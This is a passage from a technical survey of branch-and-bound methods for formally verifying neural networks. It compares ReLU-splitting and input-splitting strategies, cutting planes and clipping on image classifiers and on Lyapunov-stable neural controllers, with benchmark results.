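On the full set of properties for the larger network, BaBSR clearly outperformed the mixed-integer solver and ERAN. On the smaller network, its lead shrank as the properties became harder, and the mixed-integer solver was slightly better on the hardest ones. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits. This weakness would not show on the larger network, because its linear programs are slow to solve and leave time for far fewer splits.

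### Changing only the number of inputs

The PCAMNIST test set varies one feature of a network at a time. Its networks take principal components of MNIST images, which are weighted sums of pixels, as inputs, so the number of inputs can vary. The base network has 10 inputs and 4 layers of 25 neurons, and the property being verified is true with a margin of 1,000. Other versions have 5, 25, 100, 500 or 784 inputs.

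Nearly all methods took longer to verify properties as the number of inputs grew. ReLU splitting slowed down too, although the number of neurons stayed the same. One likely reason is that more inputs allow more combinations of neuron states, as expected from the region counts. Another is that each additional input can widen the neurons' ranges, making more of them unstable. Wider layers and smaller margins also slowed verification. Bunel and colleagues advise caution about generalising because the whole set contains only 27 networks. Their plots show running times rather than tree sizes.

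### β-CROWN and frozen ranges

Linear programs were the main bottleneck on the larger MNIST network. β-CROWN avoids them by using bound propagation with a multiplier for each split constraint. A small example shows why it needs the multipliers. Let

f(x) = 0.5 + 2 · ReLU(x) − x

for x in [−1, 1], which equals 0.5 + |x|. Without a split, a lower line of slope ½ for the ReLU gives the exact bound, 0.5. If the verifier fixes the neuron as active and ignores the constraint x ≥ 0, the function becomes 0.5 + x. Its minimum over the box is −0.5, so the split has made the bound worse.

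β-CROWN subtracts βx, with β ≥ 0. Where x ≥ 0, this can only lower the function, so 0.5 + (1 − β)x is a valid lower bound on this part for every such β. With β = 1, the bound is 0.5 again.

Bounding f takes one backward pass, while refreshing both ends of every neuron's range takes 9,608 passes for 4,804 ReLUs. Passes for early layers are shorter and a graphics processor can run many in parallel, but refreshing the ranges still takes thousands of times as much computation. Freezing the ranges lets the verifier spend that time on more subproblems.

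Freezing the ranges can make the tree much larger. Suppose that with refreshed ranges every split would also make one other, equally important neuron stable. The verifier would then need half as many splits on each path, and a tree with a million leaves would shrink to a thousand. Even so, refreshing would not save time if it made each subproblem several thousand times slower. Freezing enlarges the tree even more when a split would stabilise many neurons at once, as in network B. Zhou and colleagues' clipping, which undoes part of this increase, also reduced the number of subproblems on image benchmarks.

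### Effects on later layers

After a split, some verifiers recompute ranges for only part of the network. Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* recomputes them only for layers after the split neuron. It describes two ways a split improves the final bound. The direct effect is to remove the neuron's own error from the output. The indirect effect is to narrow the ranges of later neurons, which reduces their errors. BaBSR's score leaves out the indirect effect.

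DeepSplit estimates the indirect effect by recording how much error each neuron adds to the range of every later neuron. Suppose the upper end of neuron B's range is 2, and neuron A adds 0.5 of that. Splitting A would lower the upper end by about 0.5, a quarter of the distance to zero, where B would be stable. DeepSplit therefore adds a quarter of B's score to A's. It works backwards from the last hidden layer, so B's score already includes B's effect on the neurons after it.

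The same rule can score an input. The fraction is then the expected reduction in the neuron's range divided by the width of that range, or 1/1,568 for the neuron with 784 pixels. DeepSplit can therefore compare pixels and neurons on one scale. It allows input splits only down to a chosen depth, because otherwise the search might never finish splitting the ReLUs.

Henriksen and Lomuscio switched off parts of their method on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons:

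| Version of DeepSplit | Properties solved | Time | Mean number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 75 | 31.6 s | 8,643 |
| Direct effect only | 75 | 429.9 s | 174,040 |
| Looser encoding of split constraints | 75 | 184.7 s | 82,966 |
| Without backward bound propagation | 72 | 5,568.3 s | 1,470,569 |

Ignoring the indirect effect made the search about 20 times larger. Removing backward propagation, which left only the looser of DeepSplit's two bounding methods, made it about 170 times larger. As on ACAS Xu, better bounds reduced the tree more than better choices of split did. The looser encoding assumes the worst-case error separately for each split constraint, while the complete method uses shared variables to keep the errors consistent across constraints.

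### Bounding several neurons together

Tightening the relaxation can also shrink the tree. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) adds constraints that link the inputs and outputs of several neurons in a layer. Its verifier, MN-BaB, gives each of these constraints a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits, so it needs no linear programming solver.

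MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose splits. If a multiplier is positive after tuning, its constraint is limiting the bound. MN-BaB scores each neuron by adding up its weight in all such constraints, and splits the neuron with the highest score. It can also divide the score by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the next bounds. This favours later layers, since a split there requires computing fewer new ranges, and it made verification around 50% faster.

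Ferrari and colleagues tested these additions on two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. Joint constraints reduced the number of subproblems needed to prove the same bound by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and the new choice of splits reduced it by another factor of 10 to 100. The number of images proved robust increased much less. On the harder network, with ε = 1/255, MN-BaB proved robustness for 42 of 100 images using single-neuron relaxations and BaBSR's scores. Joint constraints raised this to 47, the new scores to 51, and adjusting the scores for computation to 55. Attacks had ruled out 25 of the images, so at most 75 could be proved robust.

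These two results are compatible because tree size grows exponentially with the number of splits per path. Making a full binary tree 100 times smaller removes fewer than seven levels, so a property whose tree is 30 levels too deep still can't be proved. Without any splitting, joint constraints raised the number of proofs on the harder network from 30 to 39, but they also raised the average time from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds.

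In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) reduce this computation by deriving joint constraints for only a few neurons. They choose these neurons with rules designed to select neurons for splitting, reasoning that a neuron worth splitting probably has a loose relaxation. With this change, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks, in 17% less time.

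### Learning from closed subproblems

BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derives its cutting planes from closed subproblems, so closing one subproblem can help with others.

BICCOS represents the state of each unstable neuron by a number sⱼ, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The relaxation allows every value in between. Suppose the search closes a subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are inactive. No violation can then have both neurons inactive, so any violation satisfies

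s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1.

This cutting plane rules out relaxed solutions such as s₁ = s₃ = 0.4, even in subproblems where the verifier has split neither neuron.

However, this constraint is useless within the tree that produced it, because neuron 1 or neuron 3 is already active in every other subproblem. BICCOS tries to strengthen the constraint by removing splits that contributed little to the bound and checking whether the remaining ones still close the subproblem. If it still closes with neuron 1 inactive and neuron 3 undecided, the new constraint is s₁ ≥ 1, so the verifier can treat neuron 1 as active everywhere. BICCOS also builds several shallow trees with different splits before the main search, since a constraint from one tree can be useful in another.

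With these constraints, the order of the search affects tree size even for true properties. For plain branch and bound, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* reports that a better order made verification up to 25 times faster on MNIST and 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, and helped particularly on false properties. BICCOS instead searches level by level, because subproblems near the root have few splits and therefore give stronger constraints.

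The table compares BICCOS with β-CROWN and with GCP-CROWN, which takes its cutting planes from an integer-programming solver. The last two benchmarks come from the 2024 verification competition and use larger classifiers for 100 and 200 classes.

| Network or benchmark | Mean subproblems: β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Properties proved: β-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 3,145 | 5,469 | 2,858 | 71.0% | 75.5% |
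| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 63,810 | 28,559 | 9,903 | 45.5% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 | 17,310 | 12,783 | 47.5% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 | 18,271 | 10,060 | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| cifar100-2024 | 1,886 | 1,884 | 1,216 | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 907 | 809 | 874 | 67.5% | 70.0% |

BICCOS proved more properties than β-CROWN in every row, and its average tree was smaller in every row except CNN-A-Mix-4, where it was more than six times as large. This may be because the averages cover only solved properties, so solving additional hard ones can raise them. On the two competition benchmarks, the networks were too large for the integer-programming solver to produce any cutting planes for GCP-CROWN.

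### Splitting where the bound fails

BaBSR uses the largest gap of each triangle, but the triangle may be tight at the input where the lower bound fails. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, measure each gap at that input instead. The affine lower bound from bound propagation, p·x + q, is smallest at a corner of the input box, which the verifier can find from the signs of p. If f is positive at that corner but the lower bound is negative, the relaxation error there has made the bound negative.

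In their example, neuron A has range [−2, 18] and neuron B has range [−4, 4], with equal influence on the output. At the corner, A's input is 8 and B's is 0, which makes A's gap 1 and B's gap 2. B therefore causes more of the error, and Li and colleagues' rule would split it, whereas a rule based on width would split A. BaBSR would probably split B too, because the largest gap over each neuron's range is 1.8 for A and 2 for B. If B's input at the corner were 3, its gap there would be 0.5, so Li and colleagues' rule would split A, while BaBSR would probably still split B.

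Their score, DRG, multiplies this local gap by the neuron's influence. It ignores neurons whose lower line enters the bound, because the verifier can already improve that line by tuning its slope. When Li and colleagues included those neurons, the average number of branches on one CIFAR-10 network rose from 578 to 43,855 across the properties that both versions solved.

The table compares DRG with BaBSR and with FSB, a slower rule that computes the bounds resulting from each of a few promising splits. It gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets.

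| Network | BaBSR | DRG | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 651 (0) |

DRG made a large difference only on the Deep network. On the Wide network, it needed no more branches than BaBSR for 83% of properties, but a few very large trees raised its mean above BaBSR's. FSB had the lowest mean on all four networks. The medians are far below the means, so most of these properties close at or near the root, and a small minority accounts for most of the branches.

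### Small perturbations and training for stability

So many properties close near the root partly because a small ε keeps most neurons stable. Let z₀ be the input of a first-layer neuron for the unperturbed image, and let vₖ be its incoming weights. The neuron is unstable exactly when

|z₀| < ε · Σₖ |vₖ|.

For the neuron with 784 pixels, the sum is 39.2. Suppose a layer has 256 such neurons, whose z₀ values are spread evenly between −4 and 4.

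| ε | Perturbation can move z by | Unstable neurons | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.784 | 50 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 125 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 3.92 | 251 | 328 |

The number of unstable neurons and their average gap both grow in proportion to ε. The total gap therefore grows with the square of ε, while the margin can only shrink. In later layers, the ranges also depend on the errors of earlier neurons, so u can grow faster.

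The inequality suggests that training can lower u by making the weights smaller or by moving z₀ away from zero. Training for stability adds a penalty to the objective for every neuron whose range crosses zero. For example, the penalty can increase with −lⱼuⱼ, which is positive only for unstable neurons. A heavy penalty can make the classifier less accurate, since the network needs some neurons to change state between images.

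Training for robustness can have a similar effect without targeting individual neurons. The two CIFAR-10 networks of Ferrari and colleagues differ only in how strongly training regularised them. The weakly regularised network classified 84% of images correctly, and quickly computed single-neuron bounds proved robustness for 30 of 100 images without any split. For the strongly regularised network, the figures were 79% and 58. Splitting with the same bounds added 12 proofs on the first network but only 3 on the second, where just 71 images were still candidates for a proof after attacks. Ferrari and colleagues explain that each split achieves less when many neurons are unstable. Stronger regularisation may also have increased the margins, so the difference may not be due entirely to fewer unstable neurons.

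The solved trees are also far below the limit of 2^u. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN's average of 63,810 subproblems is about the size of a full binary tree with 15 splits on each path. A property can have many more than 15 unstable neurons and still be provable if most of those neurons have gaps small enough that they don't need to be split.

### Where ReLU splitting still times out

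Success rates on small image networks are high but depend on the network. In Li and colleagues' tests, at most 5% of properties timed out with any of the three rules. On CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS proved 54.5% of properties within 200 seconds each, and attacks showed that at most 65% could be true. The gap between what was proved and what could be true was much larger for MN-BaB on a deeper CIFAR-10 network trained for high accuracy, where it proved robustness for 23 of the 70 images that could be robust.

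Verifiers leave more properties undecided on larger classifiers. On cifar100-2024, BICCOS proved 125 of the at most 168 properties that could be true, leaving 43 undecided. On tinyimagenet-2024, it proved 140 of at most 157, leaving 17. Some of the undecided properties may be false. The networks in these benchmarks have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters, so each bound takes longer to compute and fewer subproblems fit into the time limit. This probably explains why the solved trees are so small, averaging about 900 to 1,900 subproblems. A tree with 60,000 subproblems, which β-CROWN could finish on a small CIFAR-10 network, would probably time out here.

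## Neural controllers with stability certificates

A neural controller reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and chooses a force. Engineers want a proof that the machine settles at a target state, the equilibrium, from every starting state in some region. The controller has few inputs, but the verifier has to cover a wide range of each, whereas an image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, each with a narrow range.

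### What the verifier has to prove

The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If the machine also cannot leave the region, it must approach the equilibrium. For neural controllers, researchers often train V together with the controller and then verify both.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, give a condition for systems that move in discrete steps. Let x be the current state, x⁺ the next state and B a box of states. For every x in B, at least one of these must hold:

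- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for a fixed κ > 0, and x⁺ is still in B.
- V(x) ≥ ρ, which means that x lies outside the region that the proof covers.

The certified region is the part of B where V is below ρ. Minimum and maximum operations combine these conditions into a single function f, as for any other property, and the verifier must show that f is never negative on B. As *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) explains, the verifier only needs to consider one step at a time. After each step, the state is still in the region, so the same proof applies to the next step.

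In a small example from Yang and colleagues, both states lie in [−1, 1], each step moves the system to x⁺ = 0.9x, and V is x₁² + x₂². Then V(x⁺) = 0.81V(x), so with κ = 0.1 the first condition holds on the whole square, with a margin of 0.09V(x). Earlier methods accepted only a level set of V that fits inside B, which here is the disc of radius 1.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) treats continuous-time systems. Its verifier has to prove that V decreases as the system moves and that the system never leaves the box. Two of the systems are a cart that balances a pole, with 4 state variables (the cart's position, the pole's angle and their rates of change), and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with 6 (two position coordinates, a tilt angle and their rates of change).

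### Why these tasks use input splitting

These systems have 4 or 6 inputs, about as many as ACAS Xu, but their input boxes are much larger. The cart-pole's intervals extend 4.8, 3.6, 13.2 and 13.2 to either side of the centre, and one of the quadrotor's extends 88.8. If a first-layer neuron adds the four cart-pole states with weights of ±0.5, its pre-activation can change by 17.4 in either direction, so the neuron is unstable unless its pre-activation at the centre is at least 17.4 from zero. By the rough estimate for image classifiers, a ReLU split removes more of the gap than an input split only when fewer than 2d neurons are unstable, where d is the number of inputs. For the quadrotor, 2d is 12.

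The function f also contains operations other than ReLU. The quadrotor's sideways acceleration is the total thrust, which comes from the neural controller, multiplied by the sine of the tilt. The cart-pole's equations include a division. In continuous time, the verifier must also bound the gradient of V multiplied by the velocity. According to Li and colleagues, these products are hard to bound well with linear functions, which limits verification in higher dimensions.

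ReLU splitting cannot remove the relaxation gap that comes from products and sines. If a network multiplies two numbers whose ranges have half-widths r₁ and r₂, even the tightest convex relaxation of the product has a gap of r₁r₂ at the centre. Fixing every ReLU does not make f affine, so a branch of the search tree can still be unverified after all u unstable ReLUs have been split. A verifier can also split a sine or a product at a chosen value, but the function is still curved on both sides. Splitting the input domain shrinks r₁ and r₂ directly, and halving both reduces the product's gap to a quarter.

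### Near the equilibrium

The margin shrinks to zero at the equilibrium because V is already at its minimum there. In the example, the margin is 0.09 at distance 1 and 0.0009 at distance 0.1. Input splitting can adapt by using large boxes far from the equilibrium and small ones close to it. ReLU splits divide the domain where neurons switch between active and inactive, which may be far from the equilibrium.

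Adapting the box size is not always enough, because the cluster problem arises here too. At distance t from the equilibrium, the slack is only 0.09t². With six states, each halving of the distance therefore multiplies the number of boxes by 64 under first-order bounds but leaves it unchanged under second-order bounds. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) develops second-order bounds using limits on the first and second derivatives of a smooth network. These take slightly longer to compute for each box but greatly reduce the search.

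The choice of V also affects the number of boxes. One version Yang and colleagues use contains a sum of absolute values, so the slack can have a sharp minimum at the equilibrium. When it does, first-order bounds are enough to keep the number of boxes constant.

The search still has to cover infinitely many distances from the equilibrium, as in the zero-margin problem, unless the bound becomes exact or the verifier leaves out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Yang and colleagues changed their verifier's splitting rule to prioritize cuts at the equilibrium, because the bounds there have to be especially tight.

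Li and colleagues leave out the small region where V is below a threshold c₁. Their verifier proves that V decreases wherever it is between c₁ and a larger threshold c₂, and that the system cannot leave the box from this region. Every path that starts with V ≤ c₂ therefore reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. Earlier work left out a rectangle and gave no guarantee about what happens inside it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the region left out was less than 0.1% of the certified region.

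The verifier can also adjust the thresholds during the search. It looks for a violation in the box with the worst bound, and if it finds one, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude it. The boxes it has already closed stay closed, because each change only weakens the property. Otherwise, it would have to restart the search for each pair of thresholds it tries.

### Using a bound that failed

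When branch and bound cannot close a box, it normally discards the affine bound it has just computed and splits the box. Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, keeps this bound. Suppose bound propagation finds that f(x) ≥ p·x + q on the box, but the minimum of p·x + q is a negative number M. The bound does not prove the property on the whole box, but it does prove it wherever p·x + q is positive. Only the part where

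p·x + q ≤ 0

is still open. The method applies this constraint in the following steps:

1. Split the box in two and pass the constraint on to both halves.
2. Shrink each half to the smallest box that contains all its points satisfying the constraint. This is relaxed clipping. If no such point exists, the half is closed.
3. Use the constraint to narrow the ranges of selected hidden neurons. This is complete clipping.
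4. Compute a new affine bound on f and repeat.

For relaxed clipping with one constraint, Zhou and colleagues derive an exact formula. On a box with centre m and half-widths εₖ, coordinate i has the new limit

[−q − Σₖ≠ᵢ (pₖmₖ − |pₖ|εₖ)] / pᵢ.

This is an upper limit if pᵢ is positive and a lower limit if pᵢ is negative. We get the formula by setting the other coordinates to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy and solving for xᵢ. We can simplify it using the failed bound M. At most a length of |M|/|pᵢ| remains of each interval, measured from the end where p·x + q is smallest.

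Zhou and colleagues illustrate clipping with a network that has two inputs, x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1], and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

Their output is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), which is −1 at the corner (2, 1). If we add 1.5 to the output, the property f > 0 is true with a margin of 0.5. At the root, the ranges are [−2, 22] for z₁ and [−13, 5] for z₂, and the best affine bound is

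f(x) ≥ (105 − 7x₁ − 121x₂)/18.

The bound's minimum is M = −30/18, or about −1.67, so it does not prove the property. But it shrinks the interval for x₂ from length 3 to 30/121, or about 0.25, leaving only the part from 0.75 to 1. For x₁ the formula gives 30/7, which is longer than the interval, so x₁ keeps its full range. This removes 92% of the box. On the remaining part, z₂ is at most 2.25 instead of 5, and a new bound with a well-chosen slope for the first ReLU is 0.026, which proves the property without any split.

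Under this formula, relaxed clipping shrinks an input's interval only if |M| is less than the amount by which that input alone can change p·x + q. If n inputs have equal influence, this amount is 1/n of the total variation. The bound would then have to fail by less than 1/6 of the total variation for the quadrotor's six states, and by less than 1/784 for an image with 784 pixels. Zhou and colleagues also warn that relaxed clipping can become less effective with very many inputs.

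With clipping, the leaf boxes of a finished tree no longer cover the original box, so a certificate built from the tree must also store the affine bounds that prove the property on the parts cut away.

### Constraints from ReLU splits

The same formulas apply to a constraint from a ReLU split. In the example, fixing the first neuron as inactive adds the constraint x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. The smallest value of z₁ is −2, so the range of x₁ has length 2 and the range of x₂ has length 2/7, which gives the new box [−1, 1] × [5/7, 1]. On this box, z₂ is at most about −2.7, so the second neuron is also inactive and f is exactly 1.5. If the verifier had kept the ranges computed at the root, the second neuron would still count as unstable, and even a linear program that includes the split constraint would give a bound of only −1.28.

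In deeper layers, a neuron's input is not an affine function of x, so the verifier uses the affine bounds it already has. If a branch fixes a neuron as active, the upper bound on that neuron's input must be at least zero at every x in the branch. If the branch fixes it as inactive, the lower bound must be at most zero. Either condition is a linear constraint on x and never removes a point that belongs to the branch.

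Complete clipping uses the constraint without first enclosing the result in a box. Suppose a·x + c is a lower bound on some neuron's input, and g·x + h ≤ 0 is the constraint. The lowest value that the constraint allows is the maximum over all β ≥ 0 of

(a + βg)·m − Σₖ |aₖ + βgₖ|εₖ + c + βh.

This is how β-CROWN handles splits, but here it improves the ranges of hidden neurons as well as the final bound. The expression is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints at β = −aₖ/gₖ, so the verifier can find the maximum by sorting these values. For upper bounds, it reverses the signs. In the example, the best multiplier for the upper bound of z₂ is 5, which gives z₂ − 5z₁ = 34x₂ − 37 ≤ −3. Since z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ is also at most −3.

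With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. The resulting bound may not be optimal, but it is valid because every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. On one ACAS Xu property, a round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. A commercial linear programming solver, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds to reach about the same accuracy.

### Smaller trees, but not always shorter times

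Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and tested it on three competition benchmarks that verifiers usually solve by input splitting. One of them, lsnc, contains Lyapunov properties of neural controllers, and another, nn4sys, contains networks used as components of computer systems.

| Benchmark | Subproblems: no clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping | Time: no clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
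|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142,293,985 | 66,412,652 | 5,334,421 | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 2,557,715 | 1,533,068 | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4,440,252 | 2,300,894 | 2,141,288 | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always produced the smallest tree, but it was fastest only on lsnc, where it reduced the number of subproblems 27-fold but each one took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, each subproblem took almost four times as long, which outweighed the smaller tree. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks.

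The figures for relaxed clipping come from the version that splits a box first and then clips both halves. Clipping before splitting increased the number of subproblems on lsnc from 66 million to 92 million.

On ACAS Xu, most of the reduction came from a single property, for which complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from 5,474,527 to 112,431. Clipping also solved a property that had previously timed out, taking 531,381 subproblems and about 7 seconds. The totals appear to include these subproblems only for the versions with clipping. On the properties that both versions solved, complete clipping therefore reduced the tree about sevenfold, more than the table shows. The remaining properties were easy, and although clipping halved their trees on average, they still took about a second each.

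### Billions of boxes in six dimensions

The hardest tests were Li and colleagues' cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, each with a three-day time limit. The cart-pole times come from Zhou and colleagues' conference slides.

| Task | States | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1,602 s | 484 s | 142 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | Unfinished | 209,504 s; 2.63 billion subproblems | 78,818 s; 1.11 billion subproblems |
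| Quadrotor, larger region | 6 | Unfinished | Unfinished | 104,614 s; 1.47 billion subproblems |

Without clipping, the verifier could not finish either quadrotor task within three days. With complete clipping, it finished the first in 22 hours and the second in 29. On the first task, it processed about 14,000 subproblems per second with complete clipping, slightly more than with relaxed clipping, so the running time fell at least in proportion to the tree size. Hardware may account for part of this reduction. The relaxed-clipping time of 209,504 seconds exactly matches the one Li and colleagues had already reported for this task, so it may come from their earlier run.

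Splitting six inputs can easily produce a billion subproblems. Halving every interval five times gives 2^30, or 1.07 billion, boxes, each still 1/32 as wide as the original domain in every dimension. The quadrotor's widest interval would then have a width of 5.6. With four inputs, the same resolution takes about a million boxes. Even in low dimensions, input splitting is therefore feasible only if the boxes can stay fairly large.

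These proofs also establish less than full stability. For the cart-pole and the first quadrotor task, the verifier checked only the thin shell where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, and for the larger region, only the shell between 2.0 and 2.1. If V falls everywhere on such a shell, the machine can never leave the region inside it, but the proof does not show that the machine reaches the equilibrium. A shell around a region in six dimensions is nearly a five-dimensional surface, so covering it takes a very large number of small boxes. Away from the shell, the verifier can close a box with a bound on V alone.

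Full stability proofs get harder even faster as the number of states grows. Li and colleagues proved stability for systems with two states in about 4 seconds each. The cart-pole took 76,443 seconds (21 hours) when the verifier had to cover the whole region between c₁ and c₂. For three systems with six states, they searched for violations and found none, but their only proof was the shell proof for the quadrotor. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, which has 12 states, their search still found violations after long training. They simulated more than a million paths as evidence that this controller works, and all of them reached the equilibrium.

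### Clipping with ReLU splits on image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues also added clipping to β-CROWN and BICCOS, which split ReLUs. They reran the original versions on their own hardware, so the baseline figures differ from those in the earlier comparison of these methods. The table gives the mean number of subproblems per solved property.

| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN: subproblems | β-CROWN with clipping | β-CROWN: proved | β-CROWN with clipping |
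|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 12,621 | 1,037 | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 7,256 | 4,951 | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| cifar10-resnet | 2,106 | 478 | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| cifar100-2024 | 1,536 | 153 | 59.5% | 63.0% |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 831 | 188 | 67.5% | 70.0% |

Clipping reduced the average tree size in every row and increased the number of proofs in four of the five. On CNN-A-Adv, where the success rate stayed the same, the average time fell from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds. On the two largest benchmarks, BICCOS with clipping proved even more properties (65.5% and 72.0%). Clipping also helped on a small vision transformer, which has operations other than ReLU, cutting the mean number of subproblems from 150 to 85 and halving the time.

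On most image networks, the verifier clips only the neurons with the highest BaBSR scores. On the network CNN-A-Mix, the number of neurons clipped had a clear effect:

| Neurons clipped per layer | Properties proved | Mean subproblems | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 s |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 s |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 s |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 s |

On lsnc, by contrast, clipping more neurons always saved time. In a separate test, total time fell steadily from 13.4 seconds with no neurons clipped to 7.7 seconds with all clipped.

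The image networks needed much smaller trees than the quadrotor. Networks in cifar100-2024 have 3,072 inputs, but their solved properties took 153 subproblems on average, while the quadrotor took over a billion with only six inputs. The image average excludes properties that timed out, but Zhou and colleagues also attribute the limits of their method to the difficulty of the property rather than the number of inputs or the width of the layers.

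### One kind of subproblem for both splits

With clipping, the two kinds of split produce similar subproblems. Each is a box with linear constraints, which come from earlier failed bounds after an input split and from the neurons fixed so far after a ReLU split. The same procedures then shrink the box and narrow the hidden neurons' ranges. An input-splitting search can therefore use slanted cuts, and a ReLU-splitting search can narrow the input box.

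*Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies branch and bound to nonlinear neural feedback systems, defines a subproblem as a part of the input set together with a set of fixed neuron states. A verifier using this definition could choose either kind of split at each step. The choice matters because a ReLU split makes one neuron exact, while an input split also reduces the error of sines and products.

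*Hyperlyve* (2026) certifies Lyapunov stability exactly for deep ReLU networks, using parallel enumeration as an alternative to searching with relaxations.
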